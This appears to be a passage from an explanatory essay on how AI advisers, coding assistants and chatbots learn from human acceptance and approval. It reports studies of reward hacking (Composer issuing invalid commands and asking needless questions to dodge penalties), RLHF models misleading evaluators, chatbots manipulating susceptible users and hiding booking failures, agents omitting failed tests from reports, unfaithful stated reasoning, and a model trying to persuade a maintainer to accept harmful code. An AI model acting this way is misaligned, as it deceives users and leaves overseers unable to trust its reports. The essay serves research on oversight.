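All three groups thought worse of a doctor who rejected standard advice than of one who accepted it. When the advice was unusual, accepting or rejecting it made no significant difference. The American results match those of *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), which surveyed 2,000 American adults. The physicians worked at academic hospitals, and a court would not necessarily appoint them. Participants also rated how reasonable the doctor was rather than reaching a verdict.

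These findings give some support to the penalty in McLaughlin and Spiess's model of judges, which makes a mistake count for more if the judge went against advice. A radiologist who fears a lawsuit will order more tests after a warning she thinks is wrong. Grayson Baird, who worked on both radiology studies, says this causes patients anxiety and unnecessary follow-up and raises healthcare costs for everyone.

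The penalty could also distort the advice policy. If a doctor rejects a warning that turns out to be right, the warning becomes damaging evidence. A hospital worried about lawsuits could therefore have the software hide the warnings that doctors are likely to reject, which are often the ones that contradict a mistake the doctor is confident about. This policy would reduce the hospital's legal risk, and outsiders might not be able to tell it from one designed for accuracy.

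None of these experiments tested a warning that the software withheld. Jurors might treat the radiologist as if she had worked without AI and blame the hospital instead. Or they might hear that "the AI found it" and judge her more harshly, even if she could not have known. An experiment could settle this by adding a version of the case with a withheld warning.

### Keeping a record of withheld advice

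Almost everything in the example above depends on facts that only the software has. Without a record, the patient couldn't learn of the 60% estimate, the radiologist couldn't prove that she never saw it, and the hospital couldn't count how many correct warnings its policy had hidden. A useful log would record each prediction, whether the software showed it, which rule or predicted reaction led the software to withhold it, and which version of the policy was running. It would also include the person's first answer, any request to see more, the final decision, and the true outcome if it becomes known.

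An overseer could use the log to compare withheld warnings across groups of patients. Suppose the software withholds 5% of correct warnings about men and 15% of those about women. This difference might not show up in an average accuracy figure, and no individual doctor would see enough cases to notice it. The overseer could also check whether an update had changed what the software withholds, even if the designer described the update as routine.

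Logs could also provide the proof that the German applicants lacked. A bank could hide the score from its loan officers for a random sample of low-scoring applicants. If the officers refused 60% of those applicants, compared with 95% of low-scoring applicants whose scores they saw, the score would account for 35 of every 95 refusals in the second group. The other 60 would have happened anyway. A court would still have to decide whether that amounts to drawing strongly on the score, but it would know how much the score affected refusals.

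The AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and organizations that use them must generally keep the logs for at least six months. It doesn't clearly require the logs to include predictions the system withheld. Six months is also short, because malpractice cases can take years to litigate, according to Penn State. A hospital should keep these records for at least as long as a patient can sue.

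Hospitals and lenders have a reason not to keep such a log, because every correct warning in it could help someone sue them. In the first mock-juror study, jurors were more lenient when they learned how often the AI was wrong, which suggests a partial answer. A court that hears about one withheld warning should also hear how many wrong warnings the policy withheld, and what happened to patients before the hospital adopted it. Regulators could also treat a missing log as evidence against the organization, which would make it riskier to have no record than to have one with some mistakes.

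## Code suggestions trained on what programmers accept

Coding assistants show a suggestion of a few words or lines ahead of the cursor, which the programmer accepts by pressing a key or rejects by continuing to type. The companies that make these assistants constantly record programmers' responses and train their software on them. Most of the advice policies in earlier sections aimed at correct decisions, but these tools have learned largely from whether programmers accept their suggestions.

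There is no answer key for what a programmer is about to write, so acceptance is the most convenient sign that a suggestion was useful. How reliable that sign is depends on how the programmer is using the tool. *A Transformer-Based Approach for Smart Invocation of Automatic Code Completion* (de Moor, van Deursen and Izadi, 2024) cites research by Shraddha Barke and colleagues that found two ways of using these tools. Some programmers know what they want and use the tool to get there faster. They can easily recognize the right code, so predicting what they will accept is close to predicting what is relevant, and steering them differs little from informing them. Others are unsure how to proceed and look to the tool for possible approaches, and they may accept code because it looks plausible.

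### Hiding suggestions that programmers would reject

In 2022 the programmer Parth Thakkar, writing as thakkarparth007 in *copilot internals*, reverse-engineered the software that connects the widely used coding assistant GitHub Copilot to a code editor. Before requesting a suggestion, the software calculated a score from 11 features, including the programming language, the last character before the cursor, and whether the programmer had accepted the previous suggestion. An opening bracket before the cursor raised the score and a closing bracket lowered it, probably because code that ends in a closing bracket is more often complete. If the score was below 15%, the programmer saw no suggestion. The filter didn't apply to a separate panel where programmers could ask for suggestions.

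The formula's weights don't show what GitHub trained the score to predict. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, published by the makers of the rival editor Cursor, Jain (2025) guesses that it predicted whether programmers would accept a suggestion. If so, the filter was steering, because two people with the same code could see different things if only one had just rejected a suggestion.

Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, began with a different aim, which was to save programmers time. In a simplified form, their rule is to show a suggestion only if

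chance of acceptance > (time to check it + time spent waiting for it) / (time to write the code unaided − time to edit the suggestion)

Suppose a programmer waits 1 second for a suggestion and takes 3 seconds to check it. The code would take 20 seconds to write but only 4 to edit from an accepted suggestion, a saving of 16 seconds. The suggestion is worth showing if the chance of acceptance is above 4/16, or 25%. For a long function that takes 10 seconds to wait for and check, 120 to write and 20 to edit, the threshold is 10%.

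Mozannar and colleagues couldn't predict these times well, so their method uses only the predicted chance of acceptance. One model uses just the existing code, so the software can avoid generating a suggestion at all. A second model also uses the suggestion itself. The designer chooses how likely rejection must be before the software hides a suggestion.

The researchers tested the method on records of 535 Microsoft programmers, who had seen about 168,000 Copilot suggestions in two weeks. At one setting, the method would have hidden 25.3% of the suggestions, and programmers had rejected 94.7% of those. At another, it would have hidden 52.9%, and they had rejected 91.3% of those.

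The second setting shows how an acceptance rate can mislead. Programmers accepted 225 of 1,000 suggestions. The method would hide 529, including 46 that programmers accepted, which leaves 179 acceptances among 471 suggestions. The acceptance rate would rise from 22.5% to 38.0%, even though programmers would lose a fifth of the suggestions they had accepted. Mozannar and colleagues put the new rate at 45.6%, which they expect is too high, and their formula does subtract too few of the hidden acceptances. They recommend a keyboard shortcut that lets programmers see hidden suggestions.

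Tests on old records can't show how programmers would respond to a filter, so De Moor and colleagues ran several filters live with 34 developers over two weeks. Developers accepted 1.42% of suggestions without a filter and 0.62% with one modelled on Copilot's. The best filter blocked 34% of requests and had an acceptance rate of 1.44%, so it reduced interruptions with little or no improvement in acceptance. The filters were trained on data from a tool that offered suggestions automatically only after certain characters, whereas the live version could offer them anywhere, which may partly explain the weak result. The researchers also trained their filters to show suggestions when programmers had asked for one, even if they then rejected it. A rejected suggestion can still help, for example by reminding someone of a function's name.

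GitHub's *Smarter, more efficient coding* reports that a later, more sophisticated filter raised Copilot's acceptance rate by 6% in relative terms. The paper by Mozannar and colleagues reports that GitHub had also adopted a minimal version of their method, but it is unclear from either account whether this was the same filter.

### Why acceptance favours short suggestions

A programmer is more likely to accept one correct line than ten lines that might contain a mistake. Mozannar and colleagues therefore suspected that software choosing the suggestion with the highest chance of acceptance would offer fragments. They took correct solutions to 164 Python problems and used an acceptance model to score every possible opening of each solution, from the first word or symbol to the complete code. When the model was given at least one line of the solution, the highest-scoring opening ended in the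 first fifth of the code for more than 60 problems. For at least 40, it was only the first word or symbol. Short openings may have scored highest partly because of the kind of suggestions Copilot makes, since the model was trained only on those.

GitHub later acknowledged the same problem in Copilot. According to its *The road to better completions*, GitHub originally optimized Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate and found that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. It then also began to count the characters that programmers accepted and kept. An early version of the new training overcorrected and filled suggestions with unnecessary comments, so GitHub added a penalty for them.

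### Cursor's reward for silence

Cursor Tab predicts a programmer's next change anywhere in a project and handles more than 400 million requests a day. Cursor trained the suggestion model itself to stay silent when a suggestion was unlikely to succeed, instead of adding a separate filter like Copilot's. Cursor used reinforcement learning, which makes actions that earn high rewards more likely. Programmers use each new version while the company collects data to train the next one, a cycle that takes an hour and a half to two hours.

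Jain illustrates the method with a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for silence. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, showing the suggestion earns on average

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

The expected reward for showing a suggestion is positive only when *p*, the probability that the programmer accepts it, is above 25%, so a model that maximizes its reward will make no suggestion below that point. A company could set any other threshold *t* by giving a reward of 1 − *t* for an acceptance and −*t* for a rejection. Cursor's actual reward also depends on a suggestion's length and whether it leads to further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

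The company reports that the model released in September 2025 made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher accept rate. If programmers used the tool equally often, they accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) while seeing a fifth fewer. That would be a better result than the 52.9% setting above, which loses a fifth of the acceptances. The company doesn't report whether the accepted code was correct or whether programmers worked faster.

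The method also makes the forecast harder to inspect. Anyone could read the weights in Copilot's filter, but Cursor's company only presumes that its model estimates the chance of acceptance internally. An auditor couldn't ask for the reliance model, because Cursor doesn't have a separate one.

### How Composer avoided bad rewards

Cursor later applied the same approach to Composer, an agent that reads files, runs commands and edits code to complete a task. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes two ways training went wrong.

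Composer sometimes issues an invalid command. Cursor originally left these cases out of the training data, so they earned neither a reward nor a penalty. Composer learned to avoid penalties by issuing invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by including invalid commands as bad examples.

The other problem was harder to spot because it looked like good behaviour. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and it couldn't be penalized for code it didn't write, so it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. If an edit has a 30% chance of earning 1 and a 70% chance of earning −1, it earns −0.4 on average, so a question that earns 0 is the better choice however clear the user's instructions are. Users want questions when their instructions are ambiguous, but this reward never made it worthwhile to stop asking. Cursor noticed through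 monitoring that the rate of edits was falling and changed the reward to stabilize it.

Tab's reward deliberately works the same way. Silence earns 0 because the company wants Tab to stay silent when a suggestion is unlikely to help. But a programmer who asks an agent to do something usually wants it done, so an agent that chooses an action to avoid being scored is avoiding the task.

Jackson and colleagues argue that this kind of cheating is harder to get away with among real users than in a simulated test, because people trying to get work done will complain. They add that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it makes the model better by definition. That condition is hard to meet. The new training reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13% in a comparison of versions, but users can complain only about faults they notice.

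### Three ways to earn a higher reward

When software learns from acceptance, its reward depends on what a person does:

suggestion → programmer's decision → reward

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, analyse such chains with diagrams of causes and effects. In one example, a system chooses posts to show a user. The posts affect the user's opinions, and both affect how often the user clicks. If the system is rewarded for clicks, it can earn more by changing the user's opinions, for instance by stirring up strong emotions that make clicks easier to predict. The researchers prove the condition given earlier, that such an incentive exists only if a path to the reward runs through the person.

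This is an influence incentive, a feature of an objective that rewards a system for changing what people decide or believe. An objective can have this feature even if no designer intended it and nothing in the software resembles a plan. A reward for acceptance always has it, because the reward depends on the programmer's decision.

The incentive can cause harm because there are two ways to get suggestions accepted without making them better. Suppose a tool shows 100 suggestions a day, the programmer accepts 30, and the company uses the illustrative reward above.

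| | Shown | Accepted | Reward | Effect on the programmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 30 | 5 | – |
| The suggestions improve | 100 | 40 | 15 | More useful help |
| The tool skips 40 hard cases, where the programmer accepted 4 | 60 | 26 | 11 | Fewer interruptions, but less help with hard code |
| The programmer checks less carefully | 100 | 40 | 15 | No better help, and perhaps more mistakes |

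The company partly wants hard cases to be skipped, though a good suggestion may save the most time in those cases. Noti and Chen's policy tended to do the opposite, giving advice where it predicted the person would be wrong.

Better suggestions and a less careful programmer both lead to 40 acceptances out of 100, so the records don't show which one was the cause. Cursor's higher accept rate is ambiguous in the same way. The model clearly skipped more cases, and it may have made better suggestions. Programmers may also have paid more attention to suggestions because they saw fewer, as Noti and Chen's participants did.

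None of these accounts contains evidence that a coding tool manipulated programmers. Composer's questions and broken commands raised its reward by avoiding penalties, not by changing what users believed. But neither GitHub nor Cursor reports testing whether programmers became less careful, so their figures can't rule it out.

### Rewarding correct or lasting code

A company can reward correct code instead, for example by running a suggestion and checking that it passes tests. The programmer's judgement then doesn't affect the reward, so the reward gives the model no incentive to influence that judgement. But tests detect only the faults somebody thought to test for, and code can pass them without being what the programmer wanted. GitHub found that results from such tests didn't always match developers' preferences, so it also had a separate language model grade suggestions for quality, relevance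 and helpfulness.

Rewarding code that lasts gives programmers time to discover mistakes. Copilot was already measuring whether accepted code lasted in 2022. According to Thakkar, it checked at intervals from 15 seconds to 10 minutes after acceptance, and counted code as still present if less than half of it had changed. Cursor measures whether Composer's edits persist, and reports that its training improved persistence by 2.28%.

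| What earns the reward | How the reward can rise without better help |
|---|---|
| Acceptance | Short or obvious suggestions, or a programmer who checks less |
| Correctness | Code that passes incomplete tests |
| Lasting code | Code that nobody reviews, or that people find hard to remove |

A reward for lasting code still depends on whether the programmer keeps it. A suggestion that only looks right is less likely to get this reward if the programmer later runs or rereads the code. But many bugs take more than ten minutes to appear, and waiting longer would slow a training cycle that depends on fresh data.

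### One suggestion or many

Cursor's illustrative reward scores each suggestion only by whether the programmer accepts it. This one-step optimization doesn't reward the tool for making the programmer more compliant later. It still rewards a wrong suggestion that looks right, because the programmer accepts it immediately.

Long-run optimization adds up rewards over many steps, so a system can get more reward by changing a person. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a system that can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob. The first one earns a reward of −100 because Bob dislikes them, but it turns him into a believer, and each later one earns 100. The rewards cancel out over two steps, but over three or more the system gains by changing Bob, even though he would originally have objected.

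Optimizing over a longer period can also remove a bad incentive. A system that counts only the next click will show clickbait, but one that also counts later clicks may not, because clickbait makes people lose trust in the recommendations. However, Carroll and colleagues conclude that no choice of time span reliably prevents unwanted influence.

For text suggestions, the long view can simply mean patience. Chitnis, Yang and Geramifard (2024), in *Sequential Decision-Making for Inline Text Autocomplete*, consider someone who has typed "th" and is equally likely to want "this" or "they". Suppose a suggestion costs 0.1 plus 0.4 for each letter the person has to read, and each letter saved is worth 1. Suggesting a word now earns 1.1 if it is right and −0.9 if it is wrong, or 0.1 on average, so a one-step system suggests one. A long-run system compares two totals:

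suggest now: 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.35

wait for one more letter: 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5

In 0.5 × 0.5, the first number is the chance of a wrong guess and the second is the value of a correct suggestion after the next letter. Waiting is better and doesn't manipulate anyone.

The gain depends on how much reading suggestions slows people down. In a study of nine people typing on a keyboard, Chitnis and colleagues found that a glance took only about 10 milliseconds when the suggestion matched what the person meant to type and 50 when it didn't. In simulations with an ideal user, long-run training didn't make typing faster than a fixed confidence threshold did. They also found no evidence that earlier suggestions affected how readily people accepted the next one. That differs from Noti and Chen's scarcity effect, but nine people are too few to settle the question.

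Real products are hard to place on this scale. Cursor Tab's actual reward depends on slightly more than the current suggestion, and each version learns from people who have already used earlier versions. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work for hours before a user responds. The user will then judge a whole result, which may be a clearer signal than a single key press, but the agent will have taken many more steps that could affect what the user sees and how they judge it.

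### Remedies and their limits

Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding the system for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original preferences, rather than for real clicks. The system would then get no extra reward for changing the user's opinions. A coding tool could similarly be rewarded when a model predicts that a programmer who had not yet used the tool would accept its suggestion.

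This works only if the prediction describes the original user, so the researchers suggest training the predictor on how people respond to each post when they see it on its own. Even then, a wrong suggestion that would have fooled the programmer on the first day would keep earning a reward. The remedy also ignores welcome changes, so a programmer who has learned a new library would still get suggestions suited to a beginner. Even with the incentive removed, the software could still change people as a side effect of doing something else.

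Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for systems whose users can change. One judges everything by the person's initial preferences, which can lock those preferences in. Another forbids the system from changing how the person would otherwise have developed, which would rule out a tool that teaches. They also propose allowing only behaviour that every version of the person would rate at least as highly as having no system. In Bob's case, this rule leaves the system doing nothing. Each of the eight either permits some undesirable influence or is too cautious to be useful in many settings.

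Companies can still look for influence without solving this problem. With programmers' consent, a company could show them a fixed set of suggestions at intervals over several months, including some with known mistakes, and warn them before any faulty code went into use. If programmers accepted more of the faulty suggestions over time, they would be checking less carefully. A comparison group using a version of the tool that the company didn't retrain would show whether the training caused the change or whether people grew careless with familiar software.

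## Language models that learn from the people who judge them

Cursor's tools learn from whether a programmer keeps a few lines of code, while chatbots learn from people's judgements of whole answers, and those people often can't tell whether an answer is right. A language model, the software behind a chatbot, first learns from a huge body of writing to predict text. Human judgement then shapes which of many possible answers it gives.

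### What approval teaches a model

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers or pick the better of two. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict these judgments, then adjusts the language model until its answers score well with the reward model.

A reward model resembles a reliance model, since both predict how a person will respond to what the software shows. But the developer needs the reward model only during training. Afterwards, the language model tends to produce the facts, reasons and tone that people approved of. Like Cursor's model, it contains no separate forecast to inspect.

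The approval rate depends on the quantities used earlier for the two people who received the same recommendation. If an answer is right with probability *q*, and judges approve right answers at the rate *r* and wrong ones at the rate *w*, then

approval rate = *q* × *r* + (1 − *q*) × *w*

| | Answers that are right | Right answers approved | Wrong answers approved | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
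| Judges who can barely check | 50% | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| The model gives more right answers | 75% | 60% | 40% | 55% |
| The model's wrong answers become more convincing | 50% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Judges who can check well | 50% | 95% | 5% | 50% |
| The model gives more right answers | 75% | 95% | 5% | 72.5% |

Turning a wrong answer into a right one raises the chance of approval by *r* − *w*. Judges who can hardly tell the two apart therefore give almost no reward for accuracy, and in the first three rows a more convincing style adds twice as much reward as a large gain in accuracy. Judges who can check the answers do reward accuracy. The reward has the influence incentive described in the previous section in both cases, but it does much more harm when judges can hardly tell right answers from wrong ones.

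### Evaluators who accepted more wrong answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) looked for this effect in real evaluators. The researchers trained small language models on two tasks. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote short programs. They then recruited 35 people to judge the answers and 10 students to judge the programs, on 250 questions per task. The evaluators had 3 minutes for an answer and 10 for a program, earned more for correct verdicts, and didn't know whether the model had produced an output before or after training.

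For the passages, the researchers tried one reward model based on people's verdicts on similar arguments and another based on users' general preferences between chatbots. For the programs, they rewarded code that passed the two easiest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had relied mostly on simple tests.

| | Passages, reward model for this task | Passages, general reward model | Programs |
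|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval (percentage points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, before and after training | 41.0%, 65.1% | 46.7%, 70.2% | 29.6%, 47.9% |
| Mistaken verdicts, before and after training | 42.9%, 58.5% | 40.8%, 48.2% | 31.3%, 45.7% |

The share of correct outputs barely changed. Carelessness doesn't explain the result, since evaluators used the full three minutes on passages and spent slightly longer on the programs written after training. The trained model's invented evidence sounded more plausible, its arguments no longer contradicted themselves, and its code was harder to read. The researchers also tried a detection method that reads a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but here it did little better than guessing.

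Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later found serious problems in the experiment's code. It cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the questions became unanswerable, according to a check with GPT-4o, and it left the passages out of the reward models' input. The language model couldn't find the right answer and the reward model couldn't recognize it, so training could improve little besides persuasiveness.

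Chandna and colleagues reran the training for the general reward model with a newer language model, Llama 3.1, and gave both models the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward went up. When they cut the passages again, the newer model did little better than chance, though the reward no longer rose at the expense of accuracy. They tested only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the study with human evaluators. The software had also cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions in the programming task, but they didn't rerun that training.

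Wen's team replied that any realistic evaluation involves limited information. That is a fair point about the judges, since busy people do approve work without reading the sources, but a poor defence of hiding the passage from the model, which no sensible developer would do. The original figures are therefore weak evidence about ordinary RLHF, and better evidence about training in which neither the model nor the judge has much access to the truth.

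### Singling out susceptible users

A model trained on paid evaluators' ratings usually has no information about each evaluator, so it can only learn what works on evaluators in general, whereas users have often told it something about themselves before they rate it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small chatbot on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. Although the chatbot had already been through safety training, within a few rounds it was encouraging harmful habits, agreeing with extreme political views and telling users that failed travel bookings had succeeded.

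In one experiment, most simulated users wanted good advice about a problem such as drug use, but a minority rewarded the chatbot for encouraging it. Each conversation began with a few details about the user. These implied that users in the minority depended on the chatbot or were easily convinced, and that the others made their own decisions. Even when the minority was only 2% of users, the chatbot learned to encourage the problem among them and give everyone else good advice, which is steering by the earlier test.

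Some invented numbers show why so small a group matters. Suppose good advice earns approval from 80% of ordinary users and 20% of susceptible ones, while encouragement earns approval from 90% of the susceptible. Average approval is then

good advice for everyone: 0.98 × 0.8 + 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.788

encouragement for the susceptible: 0.98 × 0.8 + 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.802

Average approval rises by only 1.4 percentage points, which would be easy to miss. If 2% of users are susceptible, a reviewer who reads 100 random conversations has a 13% chance of seeing none of them. In the experiment with that share of susceptible users, standard tests for toxicity and for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) found no difference from the original chatbot.

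Two remedies worked only in part. Williams and colleagues mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, making up as much as three quarters of it. This did little to reduce the harmful advice but improved the chatbot's scores on the standard tests. They also had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking task the chatbot switched from falsely claiming success to talking users out of booking, which the filter had more trouble recognizing.

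The study's main weakness is that its users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues admit that one of their four settings was unrealistic. The effect also appeared in larger models, up to 27 billion parameters, though these are still small by current standards. A real case came in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model, because it had become excessively flattering. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably weakened the signal that limited flattery. Chandna and colleagues, who include one of the leaders of the simulated-user study, accept that training on user ratings has misled people in real products, but they question how often this happens with paid evaluators.

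### Asking for a rating after the outcome

A traveller who rates a booking assistant before going to the airport is rating it on how they expect the trip to go. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) suggest collecting the rating after the person knows the outcome. Waiting for real outcomes would be slow and sometimes harmful, so they use a language model to simulate them.

The researchers' main test used a shopping assistant that knew product features the customer didn't. For example, when a customer needed a television with 8K resolution and none had it, the assistant trained on immediate ratings claimed that some did, while the one trained on ratings that followed a simulated purchase said that none did. The researchers then had 200 people shop with one assistant or the other and scored each decision −1 if the product lacked the required feature, 0 if the person bought nothing, and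 up to 1 for the cheapest suitable product.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

The rating that companies usually collect barely distinguishes the two assistants. The method works because the simulation depends on the product and not on what the assistant said about it, so exaggeration no longer improves the rating. This holds even if the simulation has some errors, because the assistant can't change them by talking to the customer.

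Shopping is an easy case because the simulator knew the features of every television. Nobody can simulate the result of a medical treatment or a research project with the same confidence. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer chains of events will need a more elaborate method. GitHub and Cursor apply the same idea to real outcomes when they check whether accepted code lasts.

### How much an adviser can move a decision

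These experiments show that training can reward influence. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured how much an AI agent could influence 233 people making hypothetical decisions about purchases or emotional conflicts. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options, talked to the agent, and rated them again. The researchers told one version of the agent to help, gave a second a hidden goal of promoting a harmful option, and gave a third the same goal and a list of manipulative tactics.

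In the emotional decisions, 12.8% of choices shifted to a harmful option after a conversation with the helpful agent, compared with 42.3% after the agent with a hidden goal and 41.5% after the agent with both a hidden goal and tactics. In the financial decisions, about 60% shifted with either manipulative agent, compared with 28.3% with the helpful agent according to the paper's results, or 35.8% according to its abstract. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) says the study's 2026 version reports that the hidden goal raised the odds of choosing the worse option five- to eightfold.

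Adding a list of tactics barely changed the agents' effectiveness, so most of their effect came from the hidden objective. Most participants still found the manipulative agents helpful. The tactics did make the manipulation easier to notice. In the financial decisions, 13.2% of participants mentioned signs of an ulterior motive in the agent that had only the hidden objective, compared with 28.9% for the agent that also had tactics.

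*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, reports nine studies of the company's Gemini 3 Pro model with 10,101 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. The studies covered public policy, finance and health. Some participants talked to a model with a hidden goal, some to a model also instructed to use manipulative techniques, and the rest read a one-sided set of information cards. The model could change beliefs and behaviour, by amounts that varied by topic and country. But how often it used manipulative techniques did not consistently predict how well it succeeded, so counting suspicious phrases alone would be a poor measure of influence.

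Plain information may matter more than tactics in persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading AI models with increasingly skilled human persuaders. British participants rated their agreement with a policy on a 100-point scale, had a text conversation of about 14 minutes with a persuader, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers measured persuasion as the change in rating minus the change among people who had chatted about something unrelated.

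| Human persuaders | Their average effect (points) | Lead of the AI (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, including 4 world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters, after coaching with the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters chose the topics, researched them in advance, and could win up to £1,000. None of the 275 individual persuaders had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average. In a final study, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

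The AI wrote about 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the AI's replies as short and slow as the debaters', it lost its lead over the coached debaters but still matched world-class ones. Its advantage came from the amount of information it could supply. An adviser can therefore change people's views a lot by choosing which facts to supply and supplying many of them, which is consistent with the model of persuasion with true information.

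### Agents that report on their own work

People increasingly give an AI agent a task, such as changing a program or searching a set of records, and see the work only through the agent's summary or request for approval, which has to leave most things out. If an agent runs 20 tests and one fails for a reason that looks unrelated, it can report the failure first, mention it at the end, or leave it out and say that the change is ready. If a supervisor approves reports that omit the failure more often than reports that begin with it, a model that learns from these approvals will learn to omit such failures.

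Unlike the prosecutor's report to the judge, an agent's summary follows no published rule, and the supervisor may have no time to compare it with the full record. In the simple case of the booking assistant, users couldn't see that the booking tool had returned an error, and they gave low ratings when the chatbot mentioned it, so the chatbot learned in training to leave the error out.

A model can also give an incomplete account of its own reasoning. For *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic added hints to questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time. Newer models may differ, but a supervisor who reads an agent's stated reasons shouldn't assume that they include the ones that determined its decision.

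There is much less evidence about whether agents sway the people who supervise them. Levy, Yang and Pelrine (2026), in *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control*, write that nobody had yet studied this systematically. They asked eight researchers to assess five scenarios, and the researchers found most of them realistic but disagreed sharply about which were the most dangerous. The paper also describes a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, without being told to, tried to persuade an outside software maintainer to accept harmful code. People noticed and stopped it. The institute later found a similar tendency to deceive in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, in a simulated version of the test. Because the targets were outsiders, these tests don't show that either model misleads its own supervisors.

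### Does the problem grow with capability?

Human approval may become a worse guide as models improve, just as people begin to rely on it for more important decisions. As models take on harder work, judges struggle more to tell right answers from wrong ones, so accuracy does less to raise approval. Better training methods also find high-scoring answers more reliably, including misleading ones, and for this reason Williams and colleagues expect stronger methods to make manipulation more effective. Finally, a model that persuades better than any human expert could mislead better-informed judges.

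The first difficulty with this argument is that persuading a stranger about a policy in a 14-minute chat differs from steering an overseer. The participants had no logs to inspect and no responsibility for the result. An engineer who approves an agent's work can run the code, ask a colleague or refuse. Knowledge also gives some protection, since the AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among people who knew more about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less. A defender of the argument can answer that tired supervisors with hundreds of requests to review don't use these protections. The German loan officers in the earlier example had the authority to reject any score, but they looked only for absurd results.

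Critics also point out that nobody has shown that these models intend to mislead. The AI persuaders followed instructions to persuade, and Sabour and colleagues wrote the hidden goals into their agents. Williams and colleagues read the chatbot's private reasoning and found that it usually justified harmful advice as good for the user. They hesitate to infer a plan from this, because written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer. An influence incentive can exist without a plan, but knowing whether a model plans would help predict when it will mislead people. A model that only repeats what training rewarded should do so in situations like those it was trained on, but one that plans could do so in new ones.

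Greater capability can also make honesty easier. In the rerun of the passage experiment, a better model with the full text could win approval more easily by giving the right answer. The dispute therefore depends on how, as models improve, the rate at which they can be right compares with how well their judges can tell. Nobody has measured both over successive generations of models on the kind of work that supervisors approve.

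### Two opposing advisers

Judges can also improve with help. One proposal is to have two AI advisers argue for opposite answers in front of the judge. If one leaves out an inconvenient fact, the other has an incentive to mention it.

Julian Michael and colleagues tested debate with human debaters in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). Judges chose between two answers to a question about a story they hadn't read, while the debaters had read it and could quote from it. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% of the time after hearing from a single adviser, who argued for the correct answer half the time. The debates were also about a third shorter than the single-adviser sessions.

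Akbir Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without advisers, and weaker language models acting as judges were right 76% of the time, compared with 48%. Judges became more accurate when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive. Michael's team had found something similar when comparing human debaters with less skilled AI ones. More skill made judges more accurate after a debate but less accurate after hearing only one adviser. If that pattern holds, persuasive ability is dangerous mainly when nobody argues the other side.

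The benefit of debate seems to depend on how much the judge doesn't know. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Zachary Kenton and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on several kinds of task, with language models as judges. Debate beat a single adviser on every task when the adviser was randomly assigned an answer to defend. Compared with judges answering alone, debate clearly helped when the debaters had read something the judge hadn't, but results were mixed on other tasks.

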